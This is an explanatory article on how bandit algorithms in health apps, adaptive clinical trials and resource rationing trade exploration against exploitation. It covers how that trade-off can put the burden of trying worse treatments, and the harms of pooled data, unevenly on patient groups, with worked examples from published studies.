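# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement-learning health interventions, and their effects on equity between patient groups

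## How a system learns which treatment works while treating patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting, recording the outcome and adjusting what it does next. In healthcare, the program might decide whether a phone app sends a reminder this evening, which drug the next person in a trial receives, or which patients a nurse calls this week. It treats patients and, at the same time, experiments on them to find out which treatment works.

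Learning which treatment works conflicts with treating each patient as well as possible. Exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn about it, and a patient who receives an uncertain option for that reason might have done better on the one that already looked good. Exploitation means choosing the option that current data favour, and a program that only exploits may never discover that something else works better. The balance between them affects who gets effective treatment and which patients doctors and designers learn about. Both effects can vary between groups of patients that differ in age, income, language or illness.

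*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, one of today's standard methods, to a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial.

### The parts of a learning system

Oralytics is a mobile health study that aims to improve people's tooth-brushing. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Twice a day, an hour before the times the user has set for brushing, the program decides whether to send an encouraging message. Each option is an *arm*, so Oralytics has two arms, a message and no message. The *reward* is the measured outcome that the program is designed to increase, here how long the user then brushes. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each arm for a patient in a given situation. Once a week,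 the program recalculates its policy from the data collected so far.

The word "arm" comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. A *bandit* is any learning problem in which each choice reveals the outcome of the chosen arm and nothing about the others. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock but can still look up how all the others did. In medicine, the outcomes of the options not chosen stay unknown. For example, if a user gets a message and brushes her teeth for two minutes, no one can find out how long she would have brushed without it.

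A *contextual bandit* uses facts about the patient or the moment, such as location, time of day or recent activity, to choose a treatment, so it can learn that one message works better in the morning and another in the evening. Contextual bandits are the most common learning algorithms in trials of digital interventions, according to *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025). They make the simplifying assumption that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation. This is doubtful for an app that messages the same person for months, since a user who gets too many messages may stop reading them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the designers of HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks, kept the bandit because each user supplies too little data to fit a more complex model. To account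 for a suggestion's later effects, they added an estimate of those effects from an earlier trial to the reward.

Researchers score these programs by *regret*, the outcome lost by not giving every patient the arm that is in fact best for them. Take the simplest case, in which one arm is best for everybody. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ_best for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the arm that patient number t received. After T patients, in Slivkins's definition,

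R(T) = T × μ_best − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Suppose a clinic has two medication reminder messages. After message A, 50% of patients take their pill, and after message B, 60% do. If 300 out of 1,000 patients get A, the regret is 30 pills, which is how many more are missed on average than if everyone had gotten B.

*Group regret* is the part of this sum that falls on the patients of one group. With μ_g(a) for the average reward of arm a within group g,

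R_g(T) = the sum, over every patient t in group g, of [μ_g,best − μ_g(a_t)]

The groups' regrets add up to the total, but the shares can be unequal. Regret also depends on the benchmark. Gazi and colleagues define it against the best policy within a chosen class of policies, which may exclude the policy a group needs. Suppose B's success rate is ten percentage points higher than A's for 800 patients and ten points lower for the other 200, and the program must send everyone the same message. Sending B then has zero regret against the best policy in the class, but the 200 patients have 20 fewer expected successes than they would with A, their own best arm.

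Researchers cannot calculate regret in a live system because the calculation needs the true success rates, which the program is still estimating. Gazi and colleagues give this as one reason theoretical performance is a poor guide to practice. Exact figures for regret come from theorems and simulations, where the researcher sets the true rates. A study of real patients can instead make a more modest comparison, between outcomes under one policy and outcomes under another.

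### Four rules for choosing, after one unlucky start

Suppose the clinic's program first tries each message on one patient. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that A's patient takes the pill and B's patient does not, which gives the worse message a 100% success rate and the better one 0%. What happens next depends on the program's rule for choosing messages.

**Greedy choice** always picks the arm with the highest average so far. A's average will fall from 100% towards 50%, but it can never reach zero because A already has one success. B is the better message, but its average stays at zero because no one receives it any more, so greedy choice never picks it again. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give this as the classic example of why a program needs to explore. About 100 successes are lost in the first 1,000 patients and about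 1,000 in the first 10,000, and regret keeps growing linearly.

B can lose its place without failing every time. After ten tries of each message, in roughly one start out of ten, B has four successes or fewer and A has five or more. The greedy rule then moves to A, and returns to B only if A's running average falls to the level where B's average stopped. Since A's average is drifting towards 50% and B's stopped at 40% or lower, the rule may well never return to B. The chance that B fails all ten times is much smaller, only about one in 10,000. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved more generally that the probability of getting stuck does not shrink exponentially as the starting sample grows, whereas it would if the rule got stuck only when every early try of B failed.

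The 2026 paper goes further, with a model in which each decision-maker makes several choices in a row and may explore for their own benefit, as a doctor does when she tries two drugs on one patient to see which suits him. Even with these small experiments, and with the full history visible to all decision-makers, learning as a whole still fails with positive probability in every instance of the model. The model is highly stylized, with two arms and idealized reasoning. Greedy choice is also known to succeed when patients vary enough and rewards depend on their characteristics in a simple linear way, because the variety of patients then provides the information that exploration would. The 2023 paper calls these assumptions "very strong".

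**Epsilon-greedy** corrects the greedy rule by having the program pick an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise pick the leader. For two arms and an ε of 10%, the leader gets 95% of patients and the other arm 5%. After the unlucky start, B would still reach about 50 of the next 1,000 patients if A stayed in front that long, which is usually enough for B's average to overtake A's. But once B leads, 5% of patients still receive A, which loses five successes per 1,000 patients for as long as the program runs. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that a constant ε therefore guarantees only a bound on total regret that grows in proportion to the number of patients. Designers can instead shrink ε over time. In the schedule Slivkins analyses, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of patients. Leaving out constants, it is 10% for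 patient 1,000 and 1% for patient 1,000,000. Regret per patient then tends to zero.

**Upper confidence bounds** replace the lottery with a bonus for ignorance. The program gives each arm a score, the average so far plus a margin of error, and picks the highest score:

score(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the arm, and T is the planned number of patients. For 1,000 patients, the bonus after a single try is 3.72. The unlucky start therefore gives A a score of 4.72 and B a score of 3.72, so the third patient gets A. A's bonus then drops to 2.63. Even if the third patient takes the pill, A scores only 3.63, which is less than B's 3.72, so the fourth patient gets B and the unlucky start has delayed B by exactly one turn.

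This works in the long run because the margins limit how often a worse arm can win. If the true success rates lie within their margins, the best arm's score is at least its true rate. Any arm that wins the comparison must score at least as high, so its true rate can fall short of the best by no more than twice its own margin. That margin shrinks each time the arm is tried. For a gap of Δ between the arms, the worse arm can therefore receive at most about 8 ln T / Δ² of T patients. With the two messages and a million patients, that is about 11,000, or about 1%. With 1,000 patients, the formula gives more than 5,000, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of patients. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a good guarantee can still do very badly early on, when there is little data, and that early decisions in healthcare affect real patients.

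**Thompson sampling**, the 1933 method, chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the data so far. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the program keeps a count of each for every arm, starting both at one. The two counts define a curve of plausible success rates (a beta distribution), which generally narrows as the counts grow. For each patient, the program draws one rate at random from each arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw.

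After the unlucky start, B's draw beats A's one time in six, so some patients still get B, the better message. Its chances improve as A's failures come in. Exploration declines automatically as uncertainty shrinks. Once B has 60 successes in 100 tries and A has 50 in 100, about 92% of patients get B. After 1,000 tries of each at the same rates, fewer than one patient in 100,000 would get A.

Thompson sampling also concentrates its experiments on arms that might still prove best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, a program has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. The greedy rule would probably stay with the first arm forever. Epsilon-greedy would experiment as often with the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, as with the third. Thompson sampling picks the first arm 82% of the time,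 the third 18%, and the second practically never. In 10,000 simulations with arms that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, Thompson sampling nearly always settled on the best arm within a thousand rounds, while the greedy rule sometimes stuck with a worse one.

### An app, a trial, a list of people to call

The same rules serve quite different purposes in healthcare, and the purpose decides who pays for exploration and who gains.

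In a health app, the algorithm is part of the treatment. It makes many decisions about the same person, perhaps five a day in HeartSteps, so a user who tolerates a few useless suggestions in the first week may get better-timed ones in the second. But users' patience limits how much the algorithm can experiment, because too many messages become a burden or get ignored, and users who remove the app get no further benefit from it.

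A clinical trial generally assigns each patient to a treatment arm only once. An ordinary trial fixes the probability of each arm beforehand, for instance at 50–50. In *response-adaptive randomization*, an algorithm changes these probabilities as outcomes come in, so that later patients are more likely to get the treatment that has worked best so far. Patients who enrol early bear most of the uncertainty about which treatment works, and because they are assigned only once, the trial can't use what it learns to choose a better treatment for them later.

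Other programmes ration scarce resources, such as outreach calls, appointments or monitoring devices. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, stresses that limited capacity links these patients, since a call to one can delay service for another. A patient may go without a call only because someone else ranked higher. A common model for this problem is the restless bandit, in which each patient is an arm. Zhao points out that a rationing policy can pose little risk to any one patient on any one day and still produce inequity across a population by repeatedly denying service.

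Gazi and colleagues call adaptive experiments a mature application and learning algorithms inside treatments "more nascent". For the latter, they cite five publications from 2024 and 2025 on recent clinical trials, which they consider promising. HeartSteps has been deployed four times, first with sedentary adults, then with people with moderately raised blood pressure, and then with people with obesity. A fifth deployment is in preparation. The survey found no study in which a large language model reasons about a fixed set of treatment options for real users and learns while doing so.

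Most reinforcement learning in healthcare does not explore on patients. Zhao describes a field dominated by programs that researchers train on old records, because unsafe exploration is unacceptable, and then test on other old records. A good score on such a test is no evidence that care would improve, and prospective evaluations are scarce. Studies of staff allocation often test their systems only in simulation. Systems that learn while treating patients are therefore a small part of a large literature.

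### Effective treatment now, and evidence about what works

A group of patients can lack effective treatment or evidence about which treatment works for its members. These problems often occur together, but a change that reduces one can increase the other.

Suppose the program tries each of the two messages a fixed number of times in a group of 1,000 patients, then sends the leading one to the remaining patients. Slivkins calls this rule explore-first. An ordinary trial followed by a new guideline works similarly. With true rates of 50% and 60%, a direct calculation gives the following results.

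| Tries of each message | Chance of settling on the worse message | Expected successes lost, out of 1,000 patients | Margin of error on the difference between messages, from the trial phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 33 | ±43 points |
| 100 | 8% | 16 | ±14 points |
| 400 | 0.2% | 40 | ±7 points |

When the number of tries rises from 10 to 100, the group loses fewer successes and learns more. Going from 100 to 400 makes the evidence twice as precise, but the group misses 24 more pills. The evidence is usually good enough to establish a ten-point difference by the normal standards of a trial only after this second increase. Exploration can therefore help or harm the same group of patients, depending on how much of it is done.

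Designers of real systems make this trade deliberately. The first HeartSteps trial did not use a learning algorithm; it sent or withheld suggestions at random, with fixed 60–40 probabilities, to gather data. Its successors did learn, but their designers kept every probability away from 0 and 1. They set a *minimum assignment probability*, a floor below which no arm's chance may fall, which engineers also call clipping. Trella and colleagues explain that if an arm's chance drops to nothing, later researchers have little or nothing to compare. Gazi and colleagues judge that the floor probably lowered the short-term reward of HeartSteps users in return for data more useful to the next version. In the example of the two messages, a floor of 20% would mean two fewer successes in every 100 decisions for as long as it stayed in force.

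The opposite imbalance is harder to notice. A program may send message B to every member of a small group because B worked for other people. B may suit them well, but the data contain no comparison that could show whether it does. When services are scarce, the gap can also reinforce itself because, as Zhao notes, giving a group less can reduce the benefit observed there, and the low figure can then become a reason to give it less again.

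A missed pill affects only the patient who missed it, but the program may use what it learned from that lapse when treating next year's users. In HeartSteps, later users were often a different sort of people from earlier ones. Gazi and colleagues frame the choice as one between the welfare of a trial's participants and that of the wider population that later receives the resulting policy.

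## How the cost of exploration can fall on one group

A program that explores has to try its uncertain options on somebody, and those people may come mostly from one group. Exploration can therefore create conflicts of interest between groups of today's patients, as well as between today's patients and later ones. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) gave an early ethical statement of the problem in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, presented at a workshop on fairness in machine learning. They considered it urgent because systems that run their own experiments were entering services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They judged these systems by three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects: respect for persons, which protects users' autonomy; beneficence, which calls for as little risk to users as possible; and justice, which calls for a "fair distribution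 of risk".

A program that gives the inferior treatment to as few patients as possible keeps total risk low, but it can still distribute that risk unfairly, because those few patients may all belong to the same group.

### One group explores for two

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives a very small example in which the burden of exploration can fall on one group. Two groups of patients arrive in equal numbers. Group A can have treatment 1 or 2, and group B can have treatment 1 or 3. For instance, group A might have a kidney disease that rules out treatment 3, while doctors reserve treatment 2 for people with that disease. Treatments 1, 2 and 3 have average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Treatment 1 is therefore the worst option for everybody, but the program starts without these averages and has to test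 it on some patients. Each test reduces the patient's expected reward by 0.5 in group A and by 0.7 in group B, compared with the other treatment available to that group.

The number of tries follows from a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. To learn reliably whatever the true averages are, a program must in the long run try an inferior arm at least about 2 ln T / Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one available to the group. Group A has a gap of 0.5, so it needs 8 ln T tries. Group B has a gap of 0.7 and needs only about 4.1 ln T, because a larger gap is easier to detect.

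If the groups share their data, a try of treatment 1 in either group counts for both, because the treatment works equally well in both. 8 ln T tries are then enough for everyone, and the program can choose which patients supply them. Baek and Farias's formulas give the following regrets, in multiples of ln T.

| Who tries treatment 1 | Regret of group A | Regret of group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
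| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Shared data, only group A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Shared data, half each | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Shared data, only group B | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The two groups' total loss is lowest when group A does all the exploring. Group B then avoids all the loss it would have had on its own, while group A loses as much as it would have alone.

Baek and Farias show that this division arises under KL-UCB, a close relative of the upper-confidence-bound rule, even if nobody programs it on purpose. Suppose for simplicity that the program already knows the averages of treatments 2 and 3. A patient in group A then gets treatment 1 whenever its score is above 0.5, and a patient in group B gets it only when the score is above 0.7. If treatment 1 has an average of 0, its score is above 0.5 when it has had fewer than about 8 ln t tries by patient number t, and above 0.7 when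 it has had fewer than about 4.1 ln t. At patient 3,000, these limits are 64 and 33 tries. (The exact rule has a further term that raises both limits in the same proportion.) For the limit of 64 to rise by one, the number of patients must grow by about 13%, or some 400 patients. About 200 of them belong to group A, and the first to arrive after the score passes 0.5 gets treatment 1, which lowers the score again. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.7, so group B almost never gets treatment 1.

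In simulations of 3,000 patients, averaged over 500 runs, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200 patients, while group A's kept rising. The pattern therefore appears with far fewer patients than the very large numbers for which Baek and Farias proved it.

The theorem covers any number of groups and treatments, provided that each treatment has the same average reward in every group that can use it. If one group's best available treatment is worse than every other group's best, that group gains nothing from sharing data under any policy that achieves the lowest possible total regret in the long run. Its regret, measured in multiples of ln T, is the same as if it had learned alone.

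In the proof, the group with the poorest best option has the smallest gap between that option and any inferior treatment it shares with other groups. It therefore needs the most tries to rule that treatment out, but loses the least on each try. A policy that minimizes the total loss must take all the tries from this group, and their number is what the group would have needed on its own. By the same reasoning, the group with the best option bears almost none of the loss from exploring the treatments it shares.

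Baek and Farias call the group with the poorest best option the most "disadvantaged". Their term is narrower than social disadvantage. A group that cannot tolerate or obtain the best drug would fit it, but a poor or badly served group would not necessarily. The size of the group doesn't enter the long-run formula, so a small group can end up doing the exploring for a large one. With 10,000 patients, 8 ln T comes to 74 tries. That would be about 1.5% of group A's members if the group made up half of the patients, but about 15% if it made up a twentieth.

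The efficient division can be defended on the grounds that group A is no worse off than it would be alone, and that moving a try from group A to group B replaces a loss of 0.5 with a loss of 0.7. Someone who cares only about the total loss would keep this division. But group A already has the poorer prospects, and it supplies all the information that benefits group B. The table also shows another division that both groups could accept. If each group takes half of the tries, both lose less than they would alone, although the total loss is a fifth higher than the minimum. Baek and Farias count an outcome as unfair if some group gains nothing from sharing, and they propose a division based on Nash's theory of bargaining. In their view, whether the efficient division is objectionable depends on the application.

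A decision-maker can choose to benefit from someone else's exploration. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) studied several agents who face the same bandit problem. If one agent explores with an upper-confidence-bound rule, another who can see the results can keep its own total regret below a fixed number, however long the process lasts. A clinic that waits for its neighbours' results before adopting a new drug is in a similar position. In Baek and Farias's example, however, the program makes this decision for group B's patients.

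The conflict also disappears if the shared treatment is the best one for one of the groups. Suppose treatment 1 were better than treatment 2 but worse than treatment 3. Group A would then get treatment 1 as its ordinary care, and group B would benefit from what the program learned about it, without making group A worse off. This may well describe many real cases in which the shared option is the standard drug. The theorem matters for treatments that turn out to be inferior for every group able to take them, which is a risk with any new drug.

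### When a majority's data change a minority's treatment

Group A gains nothing from group B's presence, but loses nothing in the long run. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, asked whether a minority can be worse off because it shares a learning program with a majority. Their example is driving directions, where Bird and colleagues' concerns had already come up.

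All drivers are going to the same place, and two bridges lead there. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, the remaining 5%, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can take either. The program therefore has a choice of bridge for only one driver in 400. One bridge has an average reward of 1/2 and the other has 1/2 minus 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. With 10,000 drivers the gap is 0.01, like a 50% chance of arriving on time over one bridge and a 49% chance over the other.

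The program uses LinUCB, a standard version of the upper-confidence-bound rule for contextual bandits, so the bridge with fewer recorded trips gets a larger bonus. Suppose first that the program serves all drivers. After 10,000 drivers, it has recorded about 9,500 trips over the top bridge and 500 over the bottom one. With the smallest bonuses that Raghavan and colleagues' analysis allows, the top bridge gets a bonus of about 0.06 and the bottom bridge about 0.27. The difference of 0.21 is about 20 times the true gap between the bridges, so the program sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge, regardless of which is faster.

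Now suppose that it serves only the minority. Nearly all of its trips are over the bottom bridge, because most of the minority have no alternative. The top bridge is now the unfamiliar one and gets the larger bonus, so the same drivers use that bridge.

The majority's effect on the minority therefore depends on which bridge is better. If the top bridge is better, the minority's expected regret stays below a fixed number when LinUCB serves the minority alone, but grows in proportion to √T when it serves everyone, so the majority's data harm the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, the two results are reversed and the majority's data help. The harm in the first case occurs because the majority's trips measure the top bridge so accurately that the program uses the few drivers with a choice to explore the bottom one.

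Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably both use the majority's data when they help the minority and ignore them when they hurt it. If the data are equally likely to help or hurt, the minority's expected regret grows at least in proportion to √T under any algorithm, including those that discard the majority's data altogether. Yet in each case, the regret of one of the two LinUCB runs stays bounded. To match the better run every time, an algorithm would have to be told which bridge is better.

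The gap is too small to show reliably which bridge is better. Even after 10,000 drivers, someone who compared the two observed success rates would name the wrong bridge about one time in three. More drivers don't improve the odds, because the example makes the gap smaller as the number of drivers grows. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the records produced in the two cases, never exceeds 3.5, however many drivers there are. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the cases must act similarly in both, so it must often be wrong in at least one of them.

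### How much the minority can lose

"In proportion to √T" can describe a large loss or a tiny one. Replace the bridges with two treatments and the drivers with patients. Only 0.25% of the patients have a choice, and each of them loses at most 1/√T of a success by getting the worse treatment. The most that the whole minority can lose is therefore

0.0025 × T × 1/√T = 0.0025 × √T

The minority can lose at most 0.25 successes among 10,000 patients, one among 160,000, and 2.5 among a million. The loss guaranteed by the impossibility proof is far smaller, about 0.0002 successes among 10,000 patients, though Raghavan and colleagues were interested in how fast the loss grows and did not try to get a tight figure.

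The theorem shows that more data does not necessarily lead to better decisions for everyone, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable number of bad outcomes in a clinic.

Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" for a different reason. Raghavan and colleagues make the gap between the two options shrink as the planned number of patients grows, so a longer programme always comes with a harder problem. In reality, the difference between two drugs doesn't depend on how many people a hospital plans to treat. Baek and Farias show that if the gap stays fixed while the number of patients, T, grows, the presence of the majority can only help the minority, as measured by regret in multiples of ln T. Any early harm is too small to count on that scale.

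Setting the gap at ten percentage points, with the rest of the example unchanged, shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. In a programme planned for a million patients, where the majority uses the better treatment, LinUCB's larger bonus for the less familiar treatment would outweigh the gap for roughly the first 65,000 patients. About 160 of these have a choice, and together they would lose about 16 successes. After that, the bonus is small enough for LinUCB to choose correctly, and the loss stops. But a programme that ended after 10,000 patients would not reach that point. All of the 25 or so patients with a choice would probably get the worse treatment, losing about 2.5 successes between them. This is ten times the loss in the original example, and a ten-point drop in the chance of success is not trivial for each of those patients.

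That larger loss comes from a flaw in LinUCB, not from the impossibility result. With 9,500 patients on one treatment and 500 on the other, a ten-point difference is easy to detect, and a rule that explored unfamiliar options less would act on it.

The unequal burden in Baek and Farias's example is considerably larger. Suppose a treatment available to both groups succeeds in 50% of patients, while group A's best option succeeds in 60% and group B's in 70%. For 10,000 patients, the Lai–Robbins formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives a loss of about 45 successes in group A and 21 in group B if the groups learn separately. If they share data and the program minimizes the total loss, group A still loses 45 and group B loses almost none. The formulas describe long-run results, so these figures are only a rough guide for 10,000 patients. Still, based on them, the division of the burden seems to deserve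 more attention in practice than the harm a majority's data can do to a minority.

### When the variety of patients makes exploration unnecessary

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, who would always prefer the option that currently looks best. Greedy choice gives each person that option, so there is no burden of exploration to divide, and it can still avoid getting stuck on a worse option if the people it serves are varied enough.

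Suppose the expected response to a message is a weighted sum of features such as its length, its tone and the time of day, with the same weights for every message and user, and that each feature varies a little at random between decisions. Every outcome then carries some information about every weight. If a new message's features lie halfway between those of two earlier messages, the average of the two earlier outcomes, with some added noise, has the same distribution as the new message's outcome would have. The program can therefore use messages it has sent to simulate the outcome of one it hasn't sent. Raghavan and colleagues use this argument to show that a greedy program ends up with data at least as informative as the data any other algorithm would collect in fewer rounds.

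The result extends to groups. The minority's regret under a greedy program that serves everybody is at most a certain multiple of its regret under any rival algorithm, whether the rival serves the whole population or the minority alone, plus a term that hardly grows with the number of patients. In this sense, the harm from the majority's presence "essentially" vanishes. The impossibility result doesn't apply because the two-bridge example has no such variation, and a trip over one bridge gives no information about the other.

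However, the multiple can be large, because it equals the number of patients the program treats between updates. The proof requires this number to be high when the random variation is small. It also limits how large the variation may be, so the multiple is at least the number of features, before counting logarithmic factors. With ten features, the theorem therefore allows the greedy program ten or more times the minority regret of the best rival. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020), a later version of this work, also compares rates of growth. Such a guarantee is of little use for a trial with a few hundred patients.

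The shared weights are a more serious obstacle in medicine. They are plausible for messages that differ in wording or timing, but much less so for two unrelated drugs, since the outcomes of patients on one drug are little help in predicting how the other would have worked. Each drug then needs its own set of weights. Raghavan and colleagues note that an earlier analysis by Kannan and colleagues applies to this case only if the program starts with a substantial amount of data, and that it doesn't appear to have implications for harm between groups.

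Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, allowed separate weights for two treatments. They proved that greedy choice can achieve the best possible rate of regret if patients' characteristics are diverse enough. Their condition implies, among other things, that each treatment is best for some constant share of patients. This is reasonable if younger patients do better on one drug and older patients on the other, but it fails if one drug is worse for everybody, as treatment 1 is in Baek and Farias's example. A program often has to explore because no one knows whether a new drug is worse for everybody.

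Bastani and colleagues also propose a rule called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and explores only if the data indicate that it needs to. It achieves the best possible rate of regret without requiring the diversity condition, so a designer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the patients are diverse enough. In their experiments, it did better than upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. But once the rule starts exploring, someone again has to receive the uncertain treatment, and minimizing total regret doesn't ensure that the burden is shared.

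### Which of these assumptions hold in medicine

Patient groups often differ in which treatments are available to them. An allergy, a pregnancy, another drug or the cost of a treatment can rule out an option for some patients but not others. Some trials are designed around such differences. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes a form of randomization that divides patients into subgroups and randomizes the patients in each subgroup among its own set of treatment arms. Both examples therefore have a realistic basic structure, but the proportions in the two-bridge example, where 99.75% of people have no choice, are not typical of a programme that would need an algorithm.

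How much groups can reduce each other's regret by sharing data depends on how many treatments they have in common. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this over a limited number of rounds, whereas Baek and Farias analyzed the long run. In their model, every group treats one patient per round, and the aim is to minimize the regret of the worst-off group. If the groups have no treatments in common, sharing data doesn't help. If they have all treatments in common, each group's worst-case regret falls with the square root of the number of groups, so four groups can each cut it to about half. With partial overlap, the benefit is in between and depends on whether enough groups share the treatments that could still turn out to be best.

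Baek and Farias's theorem also applies only to policies that minimize total regret, which many health systems don't use. A trial that assigns everyone at 50–50 cannot shift exploration to group A, and an app with a minimum assignment probability, such as HeartSteps, can do so less freely. Suppose each group in the three-treatment example has to receive treatment 1 at least 20% of the time. Group A then loses at least 10 units of reward per 100 patients, and group B loses at least 14. The heavier loss now falls on group B because it has the better option, so its members give up more each time they go without it. Equal exposure to an inferior arm can therefore produce unequal regret, and a designer who wants to share exploration fairly has to decide which of the two to equalize.

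The most doubtful assumption is that a treatment works equally well in every group that can take it. Baek and Farias, and Raghavan and colleagues, both rely on this assumption, which helps them show that exploration alone can produce inequality even if the groups respond identically. In actual patients, a treatment's effect may differ with age, sex, other illnesses or disease severity. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* warns that where effects vary between subgroups, a single estimate applies only to a well-defined population and can mislead about everyone else.

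Group B does well in the example because everything the program learns from group A is also true of group B. Without that assumption, a group that escapes exploration is not necessarily better off. Trials during the 2018 Ebola outbreak excluded pregnant women, as did trials of COVID-19 treatments, despite mounting evidence that pregnant women may face a higher risk of complications from COVID-19. They bore none of the risk of those experiments, but if a drug works differently in pregnancy, their doctors cannot rely on other people's results to decide whether to prescribe it.

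## How models that pool patients' data treat small groups

If a treatment works equally well in everyone who can take it, each patient's outcome is equally useful for predicting any other patient's. When groups respond differently, a designer has to decide whose outcomes should count when the program chooses for a given patient. *Pooling* means learning one model from many patients' data. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes the two extremes that health apps have typically used: full pooling, where one model serves all users, and no pooling, where each user has a separate model that learns only from that user's data. Partial pooling gives extra weight to a patient's own outcomes but still uses everyone else's. Designers can also use a separate model for each group, such as one for patients over 65 and another for the rest.

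The main reason to pool patients' data is that each person supplies so little. In the HeartSteps trial that Tomkins and colleagues used, five decisions a day for 90 days would give 450 per person, but the algorithm could use only about 23% of them, or roughly 100, because users were often already active or their devices were out of contact.

### When the smaller group needs the other treatment

Suppose that 90% of a programme's patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. In group A, treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 2 succeeds 50% of the time. In group B, treatment 1 succeeds 45% of the time and treatment 2 succeeds 55% of the time. A program that doesn't know who belongs to which group sees only the averages:

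Treatment 1: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%

Treatment 2: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 55% = 50.5%

The pooled model therefore gives everyone treatment 1, and collecting more data only reinforces this choice. Out of 1,000 patients, 585 do well, compared with 595 if each group got the treatment that works better for it. The difference of ten comes entirely from group B, which has 100 patients.

Even if the program has data on who is in group B, its model may not allow for the treatments working differently in that group. For example, the model might add one correction for group B that applies equally to both treatments. The correction would account for group B's worse outcomes overall, but the model would still estimate the same difference between the treatments for everyone. The model needs a term that lets this difference vary by group, or a separate estimate for each group.

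Separate estimates take far longer for the small group. A common standard for a trial is 80% power, which here means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the ten-point difference is real. With equal numbers on each treatment, the usual formula is

patients per treatment = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 770 patients in total for either group. Group A reaches that number after about 850 enrolments and group B after about 7,800. If 50 patients enrol each week, group A's comparison takes four months and group B's takes three years.

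Each group loses about 39 successes during its comparison, because half of its patients get the worse treatment. Group A's patients can all have treatment 1 after four months, but everyone in group B who enrols during the three years of its comparison takes part in the experiment. If the programme kept splitting both groups evenly between the treatments until group B's comparison was complete, group A would lose about 350 successes instead of 39.

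### Noise and misfit

A program can make sensible choices long before it has a statistically significant result. Whether it should then use pooled or separate estimates depends on two kinds of error. Separate estimates are noisy (high variance) because they use few patients, while pooled estimates are more stable but may not fit the group (bias).

In the example, the pooled estimate favours treatment 1 by eight points on average, but treatment 2 is ten points better for group B. This average error of 18 points remains however many patients enrol. The separate estimate for group B is correct on average, but after 100 patients from that group its standard error is about ten points, as large as the true difference between the treatments.

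The table compares the two methods after 1,000 enrolments with equal assignment, for three possible versions of group B. Group A's success rates are 60% and 50% in all three.

| Success rates of treatments 1 and 2 in group B | Chance that pooled data favour group B's better treatment | Chance that group B's own data favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.5% | 84% |
| 52% and 50% | 99.8% | 58% |
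| 60% and 50% | 99.9% | 84% |

Pooling helps a small group a great deal when its members respond to treatment as the majority does, because the group has so little data of its own. But it heavily disadvantages a small group that needs the opposite treatment, because that group's outcomes hardly affect the pooled average.

The possible losses are also unequal. With rates of 45% and 55%, group B loses almost the full ten points under pooling. With separate estimates, it loses 1.6 points on average in that case, the same if it responds just like group A, and less than one point if the rates are 52% and 50%. Separate estimates seem better here only because 100 patients is a fairly large number. With ten patients, group B's own data would point to the wrong treatment nearly four times out of ten, even with a true difference of ten points. Dividing patients by age, sex, language and illness soon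 produces groups of that size.

### How early exploitation ends learning for the small group

Suppose the program pools everyone's data and gives every new patient treatment 1 after 850 enrolments, when group A's comparison would have been complete. By then, about 42 patients in group B have received treatment 2.

An analyst who later separates the records by group will find that the number of group B patients on treatment 1 keeps growing, while the number on treatment 2 stays at 42. The margin of error on the difference between the treatments therefore cannot fall below about 15 percentage points, and the chance of a significant result stays at about one in four or less, even if the programme treats a million people. This calculation ignores the statistical bias that adaptive assignment can introduce.

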